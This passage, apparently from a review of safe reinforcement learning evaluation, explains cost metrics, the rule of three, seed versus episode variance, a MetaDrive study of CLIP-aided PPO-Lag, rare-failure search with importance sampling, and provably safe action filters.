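The last row of the table shows a measure that Eckel and colleagues propose because many brief violations can add up to the same total cost as one long one. For each training episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average the worst tenth of these batch values. Dividing by length also helps when episodes can end early. In a hopping task, for example, a robot that soon falls over accumulates little cost, however badly it behaved before falling.

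By this measure, SAC-Lag explored most safely in the last third of training, although it had the highest cost in every other row. But a batch contained 20 episodes for CPO and TRPO-Lag and only one for the other three algorithms. If 5% of episodes have a value of 0.8 and the rest 0.1, the worst tenth of one-episode batches averages 0.45. With 20 episodes per batch, about 64% of batches contain at least one episode with a value of 0.8, so the worst tenth averages 0.8. The same behaviour therefore scores much worse in larger batches, which may explain part of SAC-Lag's advantage.

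A low value can also come from an unsafe policy. In three small tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lag had the lowest values late in training because it took the shortest path, through the forbidden zone. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. They therefore recommend reading the measure together with the average cost. The measure also covers only training, so it doesn't assess how safe the finished policy is.

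### What a test without failures shows

Suppose that a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is known as the rule of three. It is the no-failure case of the bound that Lin and Bansal use for learned safe sets.

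If a policy completes 30 test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 10%. After 100 such episodes the bound is about 3%, so a delivery robot that makes 1,000 trips a day could still fail about 30 times a day. To support a rate of one failure in 100,000, a designer needs about 300,000 episodes without a failure. A single failure in $n$ episodes raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

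*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

The rule also requires the designer to choose the policy before the test, since picking the best of many tested policies favours policies that got lucky in the test. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this bias by using ten episodes to select one version of the policy from each training run and 1,000 further episodes to evaluate it.

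### Seeds and episodes

Running more test episodes gives more information about one policy, but measuring how reliably a training method produces safe policies requires training with more seeds. Suppose a method produces a perfectly safe policy in nine training runs out of ten, and in the tenth a policy that fails in half its episodes. With three seeds, there is a 73% chance that all three policies are safe, in which case even a million test episodes would not reveal the problem.

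The same calculation as for episodes gives an upper bound on the share of training runs that end in an unsafe policy, assuming that the tests recognise such a policy:

| Seeds, all with a safe policy | 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the true failure rate between training runs, and $\sigma_e$ that of the outcome of a single episode. With $S$ seeds and $m$ episodes per seed, the average failure rate has a variance of

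$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{S\,m}.$$

Running more episodes per seed reduces only the second term. If the average failure rate is 30%, $\sigma_e$ is about 46 percentage points. If $\sigma_s$ is 12 points, three seeds with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 7.9 points. Running 20 times as many episodes per seed would lower it only to 7.0, while doubling the number of seeds would lower it to 5.6.

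*CRAX* (2026), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, measures how adding seeds affects confidence intervals. It covers eight environments, with 20 seeds each. With three seeds, the methods' confidence bands overlapped during most of training, so they did not show which method was better. Averaged over tasks, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest.

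The problem also occurs outside safety research. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs on a set of Atari games produced a false positive more than half the time.

Three seeds can be enough if training is very stable. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares results from three and six seeds, and finds safe average costs in both cases. Yet on one drone task, the average cost fell from 0.23 times the limit with three seeds to 0.02 with six. If the six results included the original three, the average could have fallen only to about 0.12, because costs can't be negative. The researchers presumably trained or tested the original policies again, in which case the comparison measures more than the effect of extra seeds.

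Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. This makes performance comparisons more stable, but it can remove the runs that matter most for safety. If two of ten seeds produce dangerous policies, the interquartile mean excludes most of their effect. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* sets a useful example by also reporting the share of safe episodes, the largest violation across all 10,000 test episodes, and the safety rate of the worst seed.

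### The MetaDrive study

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the test. Tetteh and Fleming added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description, to PPO-Lag. The agent earned a small bonus when the rendered image matched descriptions of good driving. Scores for descriptions of danger were meant to raise the Lagrange multiplier before a collision.

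The method was tested in the driving simulator MetaDrive with a cost limit of 25. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. Each trained policy was evaluated on 50 test episodes.

| Setting | Seeds | Catastrophes, PPO-Lag | Catastrophes, with CLIP | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
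| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

CLIP appeared to make driving safer in the hard setting and less safe in the easy one, so a study's conclusion would have depended on which setting it tested. Tetteh and Fleming could not determine why the results differed, because the harder settings have both denser traffic and larger maps. The result for the easy setting is also less certain than its interval suggests. Six training runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so an exact one-sided test cannot give a p-value below 5%.

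The better method isn't necessarily safe either. In the hard setting, more than a quarter of episodes with CLIP still exceeded the cost limit. For PPO-Lag, the catastrophe rate of 31.6% alone implies an average cost above 31.6, so these policies violated even the constraint on average cost.

Part of CLIP's apparent gain on the hard setting may come from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lag, and no such episode can be a catastrophe. Excluding them halves the difference in catastrophe rate from 12 points to 6, with rates of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without. This adjustment is rough, since some of the excluded episodes might have been dangerous for a more active driver. The improvement in average return, from −653 to −468, doesn't rule out passivity, because a car that hardly moves probably scores close to zero.

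The size of the gain is also uncertain because the catastrophe rates changed by 7 to 8 points when Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with effectively the same settings. For the four seeds used in both sets of hard runs, the change was 11.5 points, almost as large as the gain.

CLIP also did not work as intended. Its danger scores never reversed the direction of a multiplier update in 8,572 recorded rounds of training. In a separate racing task, the scores were lower on average before a collision than at other times, so they gave no warning. Tetteh and Fleming did not make this comparison in MetaDrive, and the result there does not establish that the method anticipates collisions.

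The racing task also shows why cost should be read alongside a measure of progress. None of the policies completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and average cost rose almost exactly with the distance driven, so a car that never moved would have looked safest. How safe the method with CLIP appeared also depended on the baseline. Its catastrophe rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for a PPO-Lag baseline with matching settings and 18.3% for another with different settings. One version with CLIP recorded a return of 31.8 in training but only 0.06 without the bonus, so the score that training optimised again exaggerated success.

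All the MetaDrive test scenarios came from the training pool, so the results do not measure performance on new roads. The tests on simulated diabetes patients showed how misleading success under training conditions can be.

### Searching for rare failures

In random testing, nearly all episodes involve situations the agent handles well. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail, and concentrated the tests on those conditions. They tried this on a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, and on a humanoid robot that had to stay standing from different initial poses.

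The humanoid failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a predictor on its failures. The predictor instead learned from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often during training. This works if the earlier versions fail in similar situations to the final agent, even if they fail much more often. The predicted failure probabilities can be wrong, because the search for failures uses only the ranking of situations.

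To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 random tracks for the car or 10,000 random poses for the humanoid, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. In the median case, it needed 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 1,000 and 110,000. Across agents, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

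Selecting the most extreme prediction does little harm here, although the same kind of selection makes an agent underestimate its risk. The simulator checks every candidate, so if the predictor overestimates the danger of a situation, the agent survives the test and the search wastes one episode. Searching ten times as many candidates improved the results further. Underestimating the danger is the serious error, because the search then avoids a situation that is dangerous.

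### Estimating how often failures happen

Finding a failure doesn't reveal how common such failures are. For this, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which corrects for the extra tests of dangerous situations in the same way as for extra ice in a driving simulator. Let $p(x)$ be the normal probability of starting condition $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $c_i$ is 1 when test $i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

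$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i .$$

The estimated failure rate equals the true rate on average as long as $q$ is positive wherever the agent can fail. Its variance depends on the average of $(p/q)^2c$ under $q$, which equals $\sum_x p(x)^2f(x)/q(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the true probability of failure from $x$. This sum is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, so the method chooses $q$ this way, with the predictor's estimate in place of $f$.

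To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, the method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against up to 20 million random episodes, which would be impossible with a real robot.

Errors in the predictor can still lead to false confidence. Suppose that two unusual kinds of starting pose each occur once in 1,000 episodes and the robot always falls from both, so the true failure rate is 0.2%. The predictor gives the first kind a failure probability of 1, but gives the second kind only 0.0001, the same as every ordinary pose. About 9% of tests then start from the first kind and 0.09% from the second. In 63% of evaluations with 500 tests, the second kind never appears and the estimate is close to 0.1%, half the true rate. In the remaining evaluations,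 each failure of the second kind adds about 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate is still correct on average.

Better estimates also help a designer choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing couldn't distinguish them. Importance sampling led to a version more than three times as reliable. The latest version wasn't always the safest, so further training alone would not have solved the problem.

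### Newer search methods

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the tests from the normal distribution. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 random trials would contain no failure 98% of the time. The mixture limits the weight of any single draw to $1/\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon=10\%$ no kind of failure becomes more than ten times as hard to find as by random testing. This is little help for failures that random testing would hardly ever find. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the failure rate.

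*DreamTest* (2026) identifies two ways in which searches for failures based on training records can overstate how many they find. The final agent may no longer fail in a situation recorded as a failure, and a search that starts from recorded failures may find the same ones again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each situation with the final agent and counts only new failures. By this stricter count, its method still found more failures on average than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

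*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tests a search method that gives more weight to failures with serious consequences, such as an irreversible payment. In a replay of 824 recorded trials of airline customer-service agents, 50 trials chosen this way found 86% of the weighted failures that a perfect search could have found, compared with 25% for uniform testing. The method helps find problems to fix, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

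Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address failures caused by an agent's own random choices, which Uesato and colleagues' method could not control. They change a model's weights to make the rare event more common, then correct for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and had independent estimates of the true probabilities to compare against.

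If a search finds no failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the distribution from which the search drew its tests. An adaptive search keeps changing that distribution, which makes even this bound hard to interpret. None of these methods can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce.

### Tests of provably safe methods

A designer who has a verified model of the system doesn't have to infer safety from a sample of episodes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* benchmarks filters that calculate every state the system could reach after an action, allowing for all disturbances up to a given size. A filter permits an action only if all these states lie in a set where the system can stay safe. Either the agent chooses only from permitted actions, or the filter replaces a forbidden action with a safe one or with the nearest permitted one.

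The benchmark used an inverted pendulum and a drone that flies in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds for each. None of the filtered agents violated a constraint, even during training, whereas the unfiltered agents still did after training had converged. Replacing forbidden actions gave the highest average reward on the drone task, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved it further.

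The experiment had no violations, but it covered only a sample of the permitted disturbances. The proof covers all of them, so it is the main evidence for safety here. The experiment can still reveal mistakes in the software, and it measures how much the filter reduces reward. It also showed that small numerical errors sometimes left the search for the nearest safe action without a solution, so the researchers needed a backup controller.

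The unfiltered agents had no safety mechanism, so the comparison doesn't show that proofs work better than learned safety critics. The simulated disturbances came from the same bounded set that the proof assumes, so the experiment also doesn't test whether the model is correct. For example, it could not produce a gust of wind stronger than the model allows. On a real drone, the guarantee holds only if the model covers all relevant behaviour and the sensors are accurate within known limits. The drone in the benchmark had only six state variables, and the calculations can require too much computing power for systems with many more.

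### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Lower average cost over a few seeds | The method controlled measured cost better on this task | The method is safe, or better on other tasks |
| No failure in $n$ episodes with one fixed policy | Its failure rate is below about $3/n$ under the test conditions, with 95% confidence | Another training run would produce an equally safe policy |
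| Safe policies from many seeds | Training usually produces a policy that passes the test | Each policy's rare failures are rare enough |
| Low cost without a measure of progress | The agent incurred little cost | The agent can do its task safely |
| A failure found by adversarial search | The agent can fail in this situation | Such failures are common |
| No failure found by adversarial search | This search found none with this budget | No failures exist |
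| Failure rate from importance sampling | The approximate rate in the simulator, if the tests cover the main kinds of failure | The rate in the real world |
| Success in one changed environment | The policy copes with that change | The policy copes with other changes |
| A proof based on a verified model | No violation occurs while the model's assumptions hold | The model covers everything that can happen |
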